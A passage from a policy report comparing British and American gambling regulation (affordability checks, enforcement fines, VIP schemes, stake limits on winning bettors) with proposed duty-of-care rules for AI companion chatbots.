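That promise is limited. Mishcon de Reya's *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026) points out that all the other licence conditions still apply. If an operator learns that a customer is in arrears, and the customer is also chasing losses every night, the Commission could still punish the operator for ignoring the loss-chasing.

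The law firm also accuses the Commission of contradicting itself by calling requests for bank statements outdated while allowing them in some cases. This objection is weaker, because the Commission wants operators to stop demanding documents from customers an agency has assessed, and would allow such requests only for the few customers no agency can assess.

In 2023 the government estimated that financial risk checks would reduce operators' yield by £380 million to £710 million. Mishcon de Reya wants a new estimate because the tax on online gaming has since nearly doubled to 40%. Rhodes expects any fall to come mainly from high spenders in financial difficulty. If so, much of the lost revenue would be money the policy was meant to stop operators from taking.

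Some of those customers might move to illegal sites, an example of displacement. Rhodes thinks the assessments could reduce this risk, because intrusive requests for documents already drive some people away. The pilot cannot settle the question because it did not restrict anyone's gambling.

### When operators saw the signs and did nothing

In June 2026 the company behind Betfred agreed to pay £900,000. According to the Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026), the company contacted one customer after a deposit trigger, then decided to take no further action. The customer deposited and lost another £17,900 within 24 hours, and nobody intervened. After flagging an account for review, the system would not flag it again for seven days.

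The Gambling Commission fined Platinum Gaming Limited, which runs Unibet's British site, £10 million in October 2025, partly for failing to guard against money laundering. One customer lost more than £31,000 in nine months and hit a monthly loss limit six times without the company contacting them, according to the Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025). Another exceeded a £2,500 loss limit within 16 minutes of registering, but the company did not identify them as potentially at risk.

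The Gambling Commission's *Paddy Power Betfair to pay £2m for regulatory failures* (2025) describes a third case, in which a customer gambled for 7 hours and 46 minutes in one session and placed more than 300 bets worth £20,000. The company had the relevant data but identified the behaviour as a sign of harm only after the customer's losses reached a set amount, although time spent gambling is one of the seven required indicators.

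In several cases, companies had too little automation or relied on it too much. Betfred had too little to react within a day. iGaming Capital reported that TGP Europe, which ran 19 websites, relied on automated responses and let customers continue gambling after several safer gambling alerts. Software can block a deposit at any hour, but a person still has to check whether the customer is all right and whether the block has helped.

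These cases show that an operator can collect the right information and still fail to use it. They do not show how often operators ignore warning signs, because the Commission publishes the failures it finds and most successful interventions never become news. The Commission's enforcement director said in the Unibet case that the industry as a whole had made progress in reducing unchecked high spending.

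### How large a fine has to be

A company that restricts its heaviest gamblers loses revenue immediately, while a fine for failing to do so is uncertain and may come years later. If ignoring warning signs earns an operator an extra £10 million, and the regulator catches one such breach in five, then five operators that do this together gain £50 million and pay one fine. A fine of £10 million would still leave them £40 million ahead.

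To remove the gain on average, the fine has to equal the gain divided by the chance of being caught. For a £10 million gain and a one-in-five chance, that is £50 million, and any lower fine leaves the breach profitable on average. If the regulator caught four breaches in five, £12.5 million would be enough, so more frequent inspections can partly replace larger fines.

Real companies also have other things to lose. The Commission can suspend a licence, and it ordered an outside audit in the Unibet case. Bad publicity may matter too. But managers may discount a penalty that will come only after they have left. The Commission inspected Betfred in May and June 2024 and reached its settlement two years later. The company put interim controls in place but did not meet the requirement for automated responses until December 2025.

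Several operators have offended more than once. Unibet's operator had already paid £2.9 million in 2023, and Paddy Power Betfair had paid £490,000 in the same year for marketing to vulnerable people. Public Gaming reports that ProgressPlay, which the Commission fined £1 million, had paid £175,718 in 2022. The earlier penalties evidently did not prevent later failures at these companies, though they may have deterred others. It is hard to say how much larger the fines should have been without knowing how much the companies earned from each breach.

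### Proposals for a duty of care on chatbots

The first AI companion laws in California and New York give providers specific tasks, such as showing notices and referring suicidal users to a crisis service. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) argues that these tasks leave much of the harm unaddressed. A user can become isolated and dependent over months of conversations in which no single message would trigger a filter.

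They compare the American laws with Australia's online safety code and OpenAI's own policies. The Australian industry drafted the code, but a regulator approved it and can enforce it with fines of up to A$49.9 million. Providers have to assess risks, handle complaints and report every year. But the code is mainly about harmful content and has few explicit measures against unhealthy relationships with chatbots. OpenAI pays more attention to relationships, treating emotional reliance as a safety concern. It also has systems to move severely distressed users to less emotive models, but no outside body can hold it to these policies.

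Fraser and colleagues would combine the best parts of each and add a general statutory duty of care, which would also oblige providers to act in users' best interests. A provider could not satisfy the duty just by completing a checklist. Their main argument, which is about power, is that a company that benefits from people relying on it should owe them something in return, as the law already accepts in other relationships.

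They expect providers to resist, because companies want to know exactly what they could be liable for. In their account, Britain's online safety law began as a plan for a broad duty and ended up as a set of fairly specific rules that protect any company following them. They would let regulators and companies develop guidance together, but they leave the detailed design of the duty to future work.

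British gambling operators have a broad obligation under their licence to minimise the risk of harm, and the seven indicators are the minimum they must monitor. An operator that monitors all seven can still be in breach if it does nothing useful with what it finds. A similar duty for chatbots could name a few signs that every provider must look for, such as all-night use or failed attempts to cut down, without treating the list as complete.

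*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress create a narrower statutory duty toward children, covering both the design and operation of chatbots. Providers would also have to test their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results. This could catch some problems before a child uses the product, whereas the British monitoring duty begins when a customer opens an account.

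The group does not trust voluntary promises, because a company can drop them when they get in the way of growth. It cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention". The documents are good evidence of a commercial motive, but they do not show how many children were harmed. The group's proposal would not help dependent adults.

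Hong Wu of the University of Oxford sees gaps in European law as well. As Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026) summarises the argument, EU law protects individual rights and regulates products, and neither approach suits a companion that someone confides in for months. Wu identifies three mismatches:

- Legal reasoning about rights does not capture harm that comes from the relationship itself.
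- The law treats vulnerability as fixed, although a user can become vulnerable while using the app.
- Rules designed for products do not provide the continuing oversight that emotional support requires.

Medical device law helps only a little, because it covers just one of the four types of mental health companion that Wu distinguishes. Wu proposes a duty of care that would arise when a user is in serious need and fall mainly on the company running the app. Courts and regulators would develop this duty by interpreting existing EU legislation and fundamental rights, without a new statute. That could be quicker than passing one, but providers might have to wait for rulings to find out what the duty requires.

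### China's rules on human-like AI

China has come closest to applying the gambling model to chatbots. In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, sought comment on draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user spoke of suicide, an employee would have to take over the conversation and get in touch with a guardian or emergency contact.

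The draft also called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and required providers to make emotional companions easy to leave. It prohibited companies from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. That prohibition goes further than the British monitoring duty, which lets operators offer fast, absorbing games as long as they watch for customers in trouble.

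Such monitoring intrudes on users' privacy. A bookmaker can learn a lot by adding up deposits, but a companion app has to analyse intimate conversations to judge someone's emotional state. Under the British plan, credit reference agencies would give operators data only about customers who spend heavily, whereas the Chinese draft asked providers to look for dependence among all users, including the great majority who have no problem.

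### Whether a vague duty would restrict too much

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published Ambrose's paper, opposes broad duties for chatbots. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* criticised a North Carolina bill that would have given providers a "duty of loyalty" to users, and compared that duty to the duty of care in a federal bill on children's online safety. ITIF worries that companies unsure of their obligations will protect themselves by making companions harder to use, possibly for everyone. It prefers specific measures, such as curbing manipulative rewards and requiring clear notices.

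Gambling provides some support for this. Webster and Sutcliffe found that some operators responded automatically to a single court judgment, even though the judgment might concern a small or disputed bill. The Commission had to remind them that such a judgment did not require them to stop a customer's account. Rhodes has warned against closing accounts or demanding bank statements as a "knee-jerk reaction" to a financial risk assessment.

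Yet in the enforcement cases, the operators did too little, and they had a strong reason to keep their heaviest gamblers' accounts open. A chatbot provider that charges a flat fee earns little from any one subscriber and might face a ruinous lawsuit if something goes wrong, so cutting off a distressed person is the cheaper choice. ITIF's objection is therefore stronger for subscription chatbots than for casinos.

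A statute could limit this by requiring graduated responses, as the British licence does. A provider that saw signs of emotional dependence might first suggest a break, then reduce notifications or make the chatbot less affectionate, and end the service only if those steps failed. Even the milder steps need care, because Fraser and colleagues report that some users experienced it as a loss when OpenAI and Replika made their chatbots less intimate.

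## VIP schemes: self-regulation, supervision or a ban

A VIP scheme gives a gambling operator's most valuable customers rewards and personal service that others do not get. These schemes are where an operator's marketing conflicts most sharply with its duty to protect heavy gamblers. In 2020 the British regulator, which calls them "high value customer schemes", had to decide whether to leave them to the industry, supervise them or ban them.

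### How a scheme works

Operators choose VIP members mainly by how much or how often they gamble, and each operator sets its own threshold. *High Value Customers* (2020), the Gambling Commission's guidance for operators, covers any scheme that offers personalised incentives linked to high spending or frequent play. It applies to a free bet given to one customer because he bets heavily, but not to a free bet given to every customer before a big match. Members may receive individual bonuses, gifts, and invitations to dinners and sporting events. Many also have a VIP host, an employee assigned to keep them betting.

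*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) follows one American VIP scheme member, a restaurant manager called Joe Early. Shortly after he joined DraftKings, a large online bookmaker, a representative invited him three times to try its VIP programme. Over two years he wagered more than $1 million, lost more than $100,000 and climbed to the second-highest level. The company rewarded him with steak dinners, trips and a chance to shoot baskets in the Boston Celtics' arena. Customers rose through the levels faster if they made riskier bets, and Early bet more to rise.

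Operators also use rewards to bring back customers who have stopped gambling. *Changes to the licence conditions and codes of practice* (Gambling Commission, 2020) reports that former British VIPs described this to the regulator. They said incentives had also sped up their spending, steered them to other gambling products and placated them after heavy losses.

If a customer who was losing £2,000 a month stops gambling, a £200 bonus that brings her back pays for itself after three days at her old rate. The operator may not know whether she stopped because she was bored or because she was trying to give up, but the bonus makes commercial sense in both cases.

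### What the early figures can show

The Guardian used a freedom of information request to obtain Gambling Commission figures on VIPs at nine unnamed operators. At one operator, the 2% of customers classed as VIPs supplied 83% of deposits, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. The Commission estimated that about 3,760 of 47,000 VIPs were problem gamblers. Seven in ten of its enforcement cases against online operators had involved VIPs or other very large spenders.

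The 83% was the most extreme case. Regulus Partners, a consultancy that advises the industry, calculated that the top 3% of customers at the nine operators supplied an average of 34% of deposits. In SBC News' *Winning post online VIP reliance exposed* (2020), it doubted the 83% figure, which did not match a graph the Guardian had published.

The estimate of 3,760 is 8% of 47,000. The 8% comes from a small number of VIPs who had taken a problem gambling test, so the estimate is reliable only if they resembled the rest. Press reports called 8% eleven times the rate among the public, which includes people who never gamble. Regulus instead compared VIPs with other online gamblers, whose rate was 3.7% for sports betting and 8.5% for casino games. It concluded that the data did not show any extra risk from being a VIP.

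That point about causes is fair, since a scheme could attract people who already have a problem. But operators defended these schemes as a service for people who could afford to spend more. If they had selected such people carefully, the rate of problem gambling among VIPs should have been lower than among ordinary casino players. The estimate roughly indicates how many people operators were rewarding when they should have been protecting them. It cannot show whether the schemes made anyone's gambling worse, or how much of the VIPs' money came from the 8%.

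The Commission estimated that VIPs made up only about 2.3% of online problem gamblers. Even a ban that worked perfectly would have helped very few problem gamblers, though those few probably lost far more than most.

### Who wanted what in 2020

The industry wanted to regulate itself. CMS Law-Now's *Gambling Commission consults on the treatment of VIP customers* (2020) describes a code of conduct that a working group of operators drafted at the Commission's request. Operators would not recruit anyone under 25 to the schemes, would check customers' spending and look for signs of harm before admitting them, and would keep full records. The main argument for allowing the schemes was that big spenders expect better service from any business. Conor Grant, then a senior executive at Sky Betting and Gaming, told a House of Lords committee that some people can afford to spend more on gambling.

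The Lords committee accepted that high spending is not always harmful, but it wanted to put the safeguards into operators' licences. Wiggin's *High-Value Customer schemes*, a law firm's account of the debate, sets out the committee's proposals. Operators would have to check a new VIP's finances and the source of their money, and could not admit anyone under 25. They also could not link employees' pay to how long customers gambled or how much customers lost.

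A cross-party group of MPs wanted a ban, arguing that fines had very little effect on such a wealthy industry. The Commission's own advisory group of people with experience of gambling harm, most of whom had been VIPs, also wanted one. The advisers said that the schemes had driven many of them to crime, and that many had seriously considered or attempted suicide. They objected that the Commission was trying to manage schemes that were inherently dangerous, and said it should at least have halted them until it had defined what customers could afford. Their accounts are strong evidence of how badly a scheme can go wrong, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the group consisted of people whom gambling had harmed.

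Opponents of a ban gave two main reasons. Wiggin thought it disproportionate to take rewards away from every customer because a fairly small number had suffered. Regulus expected that customers who could afford their gambling would keep spending, and that some who liked the special treatment would seek it on illegal sites.

The disagreement is about whether a company can honestly vet customers it badly wants to keep. Supporters of supervision thought it could, if different employees did the vetting and a senior person was responsible for the result. Supporters of a ban thought that the purpose of a VIP scheme was to make people gamble more, and that no amount of vetting would change this.

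The Commission chose supervision. By law it must permit gambling that is reasonably consistent with the aims of licensing, which include protecting vulnerable people. Its chief executive warned that it would ban the schemes if they did not improve significantly. Some respondents suggested that customers who failed the checks should remain VIPs so that staff could monitor them closely. The Commission rejected this because a customer's protection should not depend on joining a programme designed to make people spend more.

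### The rules that followed

Since 31 October 2020, the licence has required operators to run VIP schemes in line with the aims of licensing and to take account of the Commission's guidance. An operator can depart from the guidance only if it can show that its approach works equally well. An operator that cannot meet the minimum standards should not have a scheme.

Before making anyone a VIP, an operator has to check that the customer can afford their gambling and look for signs of gambling harm. It also needs current evidence of the customer's identity, occupation and source of funds, according to Racing Post's *Gambling Commission issues final warning to industry over VIP schemes*. It can no longer assume from a job title that a customer is rich. It should also be wary of a windfall such as a redundancy payment, which might cover a few months of heavy losses and then run out.

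After a customer joins, operators should review the VIP account at least once a quarter and suspend VIP status immediately if the customer fails a check. They should rarely admit anyone who has previously self-excluded. If they do, a senior manager must approve it and the customer must have a deposit limit.

A named senior executive is accountable for each scheme. Except at small operators, this person should hold a personal licence from the Commission, so that they personally have something to lose. Operators must also record their decisions about each VIP and the incentives they offer.

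Under the rules on hosts, operators should use different employees to check a customer and to look after the relationship, and should rotate hosts where possible. Some respondents objected that a familiar host is more likely to notice a change in a customer's speech or behaviour. The Commission kept the rule because its investigations had repeatedly found that hosts were not objective about their own customers. Hosts must also keep the relationship professional and not become a customer's "friend or confidant".

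The ban on VIPs under 25 is part of the industry's code, not a licence rule, although SBC News' *UKGC hails deep impact of VIP rules but warns of land-based liabilities* presents it as one of the regulator's measures. In its guidance, the Commission asks operators to consider which age groups have more gambling problems, such as men aged 18 to 34, and lets them set stricter controls for under-25s if they choose. An operator that had not signed up to the code could therefore enrol a 23-year-old who passed all the checks.

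### What happened to the schemes

In 2025 the Gambling Commission published a follow-up based on data from a sample of operators. The membership figures come from the Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring*.

| | Before the rules | 2021, after the rules | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators with a scheme | 67% | 55% | 60% |
| Total members | 42,349 | 1,711 | 1,616 |
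| Members in the median scheme | 166 | 36 | 66 |

Membership in the sample fell by 96%. One operator had 22,000 of the original members, but leaving them out of the starting figure still gives a fall of about 92%. The Commission usually estimates the fall in membership at 90%. In May 2023 a minister told Parliament that the number of schemes had fallen by 90%, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 3rd May 2023* (2023). That was a mistake, because most operators that had schemes kept them and made them much smaller.

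The licence rules probably account for only part of the fall in VIP membership. When the Commission announced them, the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, said its own code had already cut membership by 70%. If both estimates are right and cover similar companies, about 70 of every 100 original VIPs had left under the industry's code, and another 20 left after the licence rules. Supporters of self-regulation can cite the larger drop, but operators wrote the code at the Commission's request while it was openly considering a ban. The drop is therefore evidence of what an industry will do when a regulator threatens it.

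VIP schemes now bring in little of most operators' revenue. The Gambling Commission found that members supplied £63 million of yield in 2023–24 at the 12 operators that gave figures, or 3% of the total. Land-based casinos were the exception. Yield from VIPs rose from £19.2 million to £52.4 million in two years at the four casinos in the sample, while it fell from £16.5 million to £10.9 million at the eight online operators. The Commission's head of evidence told SBC News that most customers of high-end casinos are wealthy people from overseas, and that the growth had not come with allegations of harm.

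This 3% is not comparable with the earlier 83%, because the 83% was one operator's share of deposits and the 3% is an average share of yield. The 3% also leaves out everyone whom operators removed from their schemes, some of whom may be losing as much as before without the VIP perks. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that operators have stopped relying on heavy gamblers.

Much of the other evidence comes from the operators themselves. All 18 operators with VIP schemes told the Gambling Commission that a senior executive was accountable, and nearly all described extra checks before entry. But some answers fell short of the guidance. Several operators reviewed customers' information once a year instead of every quarter, and some did not report any senior approval for people who had previously self-excluded. Two rewarded staff in connection with the schemes, and at least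 one of the two based rewards on the number of members.

An enforcement case also shows why inspectors cannot rely on what companies report. The Gambling Commission found that the operator Octopus Game left VIP schemes out of its money-laundering risk assessment between May 2024 and August 2025.

Four operators reported losing customers, possibly to illegal sites, though they did not blame the VIP rules alone. The yield of some medium-sized operators has grown, and the Gambling Commission suggests that VIPs may have moved to them from larger ones. It also says some companies may have closed a scheme in name only and kept courting the same customers. Operators said they offered no personalised rewards outside their schemes, but any that did would have had little reason to admit it.

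The Gambling Commission now handles fewer cases in which a VIP scheme may have contributed to the problem. This is the best sign of improvement, and it does not depend on operators' own accounts. However, the Commission acknowledges that it cannot monitor whether scheme members are suffering harm. The rules made the schemes far smaller and probably made the worst failures rarer, but nobody has measured whether the people who left them are better off.

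### How American operators treat VIPs

In October 2025, staff at the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its commissioners that they knew of no American state with rules on VIP programmes (*Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The regulator had sent bookmakers questions that April. Gaming.net's *Massachusetts Targets Sportsbook VIP Programs with Investigation* summarises the answers, though the site may earn commission on the gambling products it reviews.

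Few or no bookmakers checked whether VIPs could afford their betting. Employees, not AI, decided who became a VIP. Only some companies had a procedure for hosts to follow when a customer stopped responding. The average VIP was in their late thirties or early forties and kept the status for about ten months. This could mean that people lose interest or run out of money, but the answers do not show which is more common.

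Between 10% and 35% of VIPs used responsible gambling tools. Gaming.net treats this as low, but in the company records described earlier, only about 1% of customers set voluntary limits. The two figures may not count the same tools, but VIPs may use such tools more because more of them are in trouble with their gambling.

One commissioner asked whether a customer who requested help could lose VIP status as a result. The British guidance identifies the same risk, because a gambler who values the perks may hide a problem to keep them. The commissioners also wanted to know how much training hosts receive and whether companies keep records of their calls. The staff's suggestions included a minimum age of 25, affordability checks, and an end to offers that expire quickly. The commissioners asked for more data before deciding. Their chair said the subject was closely linked to bookmakers' limits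 on how much other customers can bet.

Bookmakers commonly reward the VIP hosts whose clients bring in the most revenue, according to Brianne Doura-Schawohl, a responsible gambling consultant cited in CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*. A host paid this way loses money by telling a client to take a break. The Lords committee wanted to prohibit this arrangement in Britain.

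Gaming.net also recounts the case of Kavita Fischer, a psychiatrist who tried to exclude herself from gambling, then received tens of thousands of dollars in credit to come back and ended up with a six-figure debt. DraftKings sent another customer, Joe Early, nearly 300 messages about responsible gambling, but he does not remember them ever interrupting his betting, and he was "getting pummeled with promos at the same time". According to Pearson and colleagues, his betting had crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers. A British operator that saw strong signs of harm would have had to stop marketing to him.

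These two cases do not show how often such things happen. Senator Richard Blumenthal had already cited Fischer's case in a letter to eight betting companies, in which he called their marketing abusive, according to Gaming.net. In October 2026, lawmakers questioned DraftKings about its programme (ReadWrite, *DraftKings VIP Program Congressional Questions*, 2026). They then asked FanDuel, another large bookmaker, for its records (ReadWrite, *FanDuel VIP Program Faces Lawmakers’ Questions*, 2026). Later that month, Blumenthal extended his inquiry to more bookmakers and to prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events (SBC Americas, *Blumenthal steps up VIP probe by quizzing leading sportsbooks, prediction markets*, 2026). Some customers have sued over VIP programmes.

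### Premium tiers, streaks and win-back messages in AI products

The Commission's definition of a VIP scheme also helps to sort the rewards in AI products. A companion app that picked out the biggest buyers of its in-app currency and sent them private discounts would be offering personalised incentives linked to high spending. Its provider would then have the same reason as a casino not to ask whether those users could afford their purchases. A chatbot subscription that costs everyone the same and gives access to a better model is not a VIP scheme, even if the company calls it premium.

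A streak reward is a bonus for using a product several days in a row. The daily gifts of currency in Replika, Linky and Paradot come close to this. The British licence code forbids gambling companies to offer any customer a reward that depends on playing for a set length of time or with a set frequency, so a betting site cannot offer a bonus for gambling seven days running. A similar rule for AI products would not require anyone to work out which users are vulnerable. If it covered every product, it would also stop a language course from rewarding daily practice that its students want to keep up, but lawmakers could limit it to companion apps.

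Win-back messages target users who have cancelled or become inactive. A lapsed user can easily ignore ordinary marketing such as an emailed discount, but a message from the companion itself is harder to ignore because it can play on the loneliness or guilt that made leaving difficult. The replies that Rauh's team received when they announced they were leaving came close to this. The British rules treat a past self-exclusion as a serious warning sign. A provider could treat it as a similar warning when someone deletes an account after saying that they use it too much, and send that person no further messages.

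### When the chatbot is the host

Human hosts are expensive, so operators reserve them for a few customers. The average British scheme had 90 members in 2023–24. A chatbot can remember a birthday, ask how someone's day went and suggest an upgrade for millions of people at any hour, which largely removes the cost that limited personal attention to the biggest spenders.

Regulators could not copy unchanged the British rule that a host must not become a customer's friend or confidant, because companion apps sell that kind of relationship. The rule exists because people find it hard to judge an offer objectively when it comes from someone they trust. A provider could deal with that problem by keeping the companion out of sales. The character would never mention upgrades, offer discounts or respond to a cancellation, and the app would handle these on ordinary screens. This resembles the British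 separation between employees who look after VIPs and those who check them.

Rotating hosts would work badly for chatbots, since some users were distressed when OpenAI and Replika merely made theirs less intimate. The Lords committee's proposal on hosts' pay has a closer equivalent in a limit on optimising chatbots for engagement. A chatbot earns no commission, but if its developers train it to produce long conversations, it will tend to learn whatever keeps people talking, much as a host on commission learns what keeps clients betting. To enforce the limit, an inspector would need to see what the developers rewarded during training.

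Records should be less of a problem for chatbots than for VIP hosts in Massachusetts, where the commissioners had to ask whether anyone kept logs of the hosts' calls. A chatbot provider can keep every word of a conversation, but many conversations are intimate, and users would not want an inspector to read them. Inspectors could instead open test accounts, tell the companion they plan to cancel, and record how it responds.

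## Limits on winning bettors and what regulators did about them

Bookmakers that court their heaviest losers also limit how much customers can bet if they look likely to win. This protects the bookmakers' money, so it is good evidence of how closely a company can watch an individual customer when it has a financial reason to. Regulators in Britain and Massachusetts have collected data on these limits, mainly because bettors complained that they were unfair.

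### How a bookmaker limits one customer

A bookmaker sets a normal maximum for each bet and multiplies it by a customer's stake factor to get that customer's limit. If the normal maximum on a football match is £500, a customer with a factor of 1 can stake £500, one with a factor of 0.05 can stake £25, and one with a factor of 2 can stake £1,000. A customer with a factor of 0 still has an account but cannot bet.

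To choose the factor, the bookmaker needs to know which customers will win in the long run, and past results are a poor guide. Someone guessing at random has about an 18% chance of winning at least 55 out of 100 even-money bets. Bookmakers also look at closing line value, which compares the odds a customer took with the odds on offer when betting closed. The closing odds are usually a better estimate of each outcome's chances, because by then the bookmaker has seen late news and everyone else's bets.

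Suppose a customer stakes £500 on Tuesday at odds that return £3 for every £1 if her team wins. By kick-off on Saturday, the same bet returns only £2.50. Ignoring the bookmaker's margin, the closing odds imply that her team has a 40% chance of winning. A 40% chance of £3 is worth £1.20, so she can expect to make 20p per £1 staked, or £100 in all. She has beaten the closing line even if her team loses. If she does this regularly, the bookmaker can expect to lose money to her. A stake factor of 0.05 would cut its expected loss on this bet from £100 to £5.

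### Restrictions on British accounts

In early 2025 the Gambling Commission asked some of Britain's largest online bookmakers how often they had restricted customers for commercial reasons over the previous year. Andrew Rhodes (2025), writing as the Commission's chief executive, reported in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* that the bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31%. They had lowered the stake factor on 2.68% of active accounts and closed 2.23%. These groups overlap because bookmakers often lower a customer's stake factor before closing the account.

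Almost 60% of customers with a lowered factor could stake less than a tenth of the normal maximum, and 22% could stake no more than a hundredth, or at most £5 where other customers could bet £500.

Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. If those percentages hold across the whole sample, bookmakers had restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones.

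This does not prove that bookmakers restricted people for winning. The law firm Wiggin points out that just over half of the restricted customers were losing overall. Some may have been skilled bettors having bad luck, and others may have been ordinary customers whom the bookmaker misjudged. Restrictions can also distort the comparison. If a bookmaker closes an account while the customer is ahead, that account stays in profit, whereas an unrestricted customer can keep betting and lose the winnings.

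Many bettors think restrictions are far more common than 4.31%. In a survey reported in Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, 31.8% of respondents said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. But that is a percentage of people, while the Commission's 4.31% is a percentage of accounts. Someone with one restricted account out of ten counts as restricted in the survey, although their other nine accounts are unaffected. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond.

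### What Massachusetts found

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission gathered better evidence on why bookmakers limit people by asking for the closing line value of every customer whose stake factor was above or below normal. Its *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) contains the analysis its staff presented that September.

In December 2024, bookmakers were limiting 0.64% of accounts on average. They were more likely to lower limits for customers who consistently beat the closing line and to raise them for those who did not. Customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs, while very few limited customers were.

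The 0.64% is not directly comparable with the British figure of 2.68% for lowered stake factors, because it covers all registered customers, including people who no longer bet, while the British figure covers only active accounts. The limits in Massachusetts were again severe. About 70% of limited customers were restricted to less than a quarter of the normal maximum stake.

The staff acknowledged that they had tested only for a correlation and that other factors probably influence the limits. They suggested checking next whether the number of bets or the total amount staked also matters. The link with VIP status also has more than one possible explanation. A bookmaker may raise a customer's limit because he reliably loses or because he is rich and asks to place larger bets, and either could also make him a VIP. The staff did not measure gambling harm, so their analysis does not show that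 raised limits went to problem gamblers.

The staff checked the same accounts again in June 2025. Most stake factors had not changed, even where the customer's closing line value had changed substantially. Bookmakers may therefore categorize customers and rarely reconsider, which is a problem for anyone they have misjudged.

### The operators' case

Ten operators defended their limits at a September 2024 meeting of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2024). BetMGM, a large online bookmaker, said that limiting a small minority of customers let it offer competitive odds to everyone else. FanDuel said that flexible limits let it offer more kinds of bets, with higher maximums for most customers, and that this produced more taxable revenue.

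There is a sensible argument for limiting winning bettors. A bookmaker that offers odds on thousands of minor events will get some of them wrong, and a specialist needs to find only those mistakes. If the bookmaker had to accept large bets from every specialist, it might stop taking bets on minor events or offer everyone worse odds, which would make ordinary customers pay for a service used mainly by experts.

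Operators also say they need limits to stop abuse, such as using software to place bets faster than a person could, or courtsiding, in which someone watching a match in person bets before the bookmaker's delayed data feed catches up. They often mention arbitrage as well. If two bookmakers each offer £2.10 for every £1 staked, on opposite players in a tennis match, someone who stakes £100 on each player spends £200 and gets back £210 whoever wins.

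These practices do not all deserve the same response. A courtsider exploits information the bookmaker has not yet received, but an arbitrage bettor has only compared prices, as shoppers do. FanDuel told the commissioners that delays in data feeds were technically hard to remove, but one commissioner said she would rather see operators fix the feeds than cut off customers who exploit the delays.

A Caesars executive told the commissioners that customers were not being banned for winning. This may be narrowly true, since closing line value measures how well someone bets, and a person can bet well and still lose. But a bookmaker that uses this measure to limit people is restricting them because they are likely to win.

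### The bettors' case

Critics call the business model "ban or bankrupt", according to CBS Sports. They mean that a bookmaker bans customers who win and encourages the rest to bet until they run out of money. The operators at the Massachusetts meeting rejected this criticism and pointed to their programmes to prevent gambling harm.

Alec McCarren, a bettor, told the regulator that some bookmakers would not let him stake more than $5. In comments reported by New England Public Media (2024), he said he had specialist knowledge of sports and had not taken advantage of any system. He contrasted his treatment with the "predatory VIP programs" offered to others. Richard Schuetz, who leads a bettors' organisation, compared bookmakers to an art auction that bars buyers who know anything about art.

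Joe Brennan, who chairs the small bookmaker Prime Sports, said his company instead lets every customer bet up to the same maximum and uses skilled bettors' wagers to correct its odds. It also offers fewer parlays, because its customers are less interested in them. FanDuel had said earlier in the meeting that it still learns from the customers it limits, because it still accepts smaller bets from them.

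Prime Sports is too new and too small to show that a mass-market bookmaker could do the same. But its approach suggests that limits result partly from a commercial choice to offer a huge range of bets, including many that the bookmaker cannot price accurately.

The bettors' complaint is strongest where it concerns honesty. A shop may refuse to sell at a loss, but a company that advertises the chance to win should tell customers that it may limit how much they can bet if they become good at betting. The complaint has little to do with protecting people from gambling harm, because removing every limit on skilled bettors would not make someone chasing losses any safer.

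### How regulators responded

Britain still allows operators to limit winning bettors. Andrew Rhodes wrote that the Gambling Commission has no power to tell companies how to manage their commercial liabilities, and that no law obliges them to serve everyone. They may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, but they may restrict customers for being good at betting. The Commission does expect operators to tell customers how, when and why they might restrict an account.

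It also warns that some restricted customers may turn to illegal sites and others may bet through several accounts, which can undermine wider consumer protections. If a man bets through his brother's account, for example, the operator's monitoring for signs of harm will attribute his losses to his brother.

Massachusetts requires bookmakers to explain why they limit a customer's bets. Its regulator approved the rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. Edelstein (2026) reported in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why* that a bookmaker must notify a customer within 48 hours of limiting them and give a specific reason. If it cuts the maximum bet from $75 to $50 and later to $25, it must send a new explanation each time. It must also write to customers it limited before the rule existed and keep copies of every notice for the regulator to audit.

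The first explanations were only partly useful. Fanatics told customers it had seen signs of possible arbitrage, which identifies the behaviour. DraftKings told one bettor that he appeared to be "targeting perceived market inefficiency", which roughly means looking for good odds. Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, reports that two DraftKings letters contained the same accidental repetition, "indicative of indicative of". The company was evidently using a template. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* notes that bettors learned the general reason for their limits but not which bets had led to them. Operators had argued in 2024 that more detail would help people evade their controls.

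Some bettors reported that bookmakers had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*. The regulator replied that it had not written the rule with closures in mind and would follow up if they became a common substitute. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens. The reports still point to a weakness in the rule, because a customer who could still bet $25 is worse off if the company responds to the rule by closing the account.

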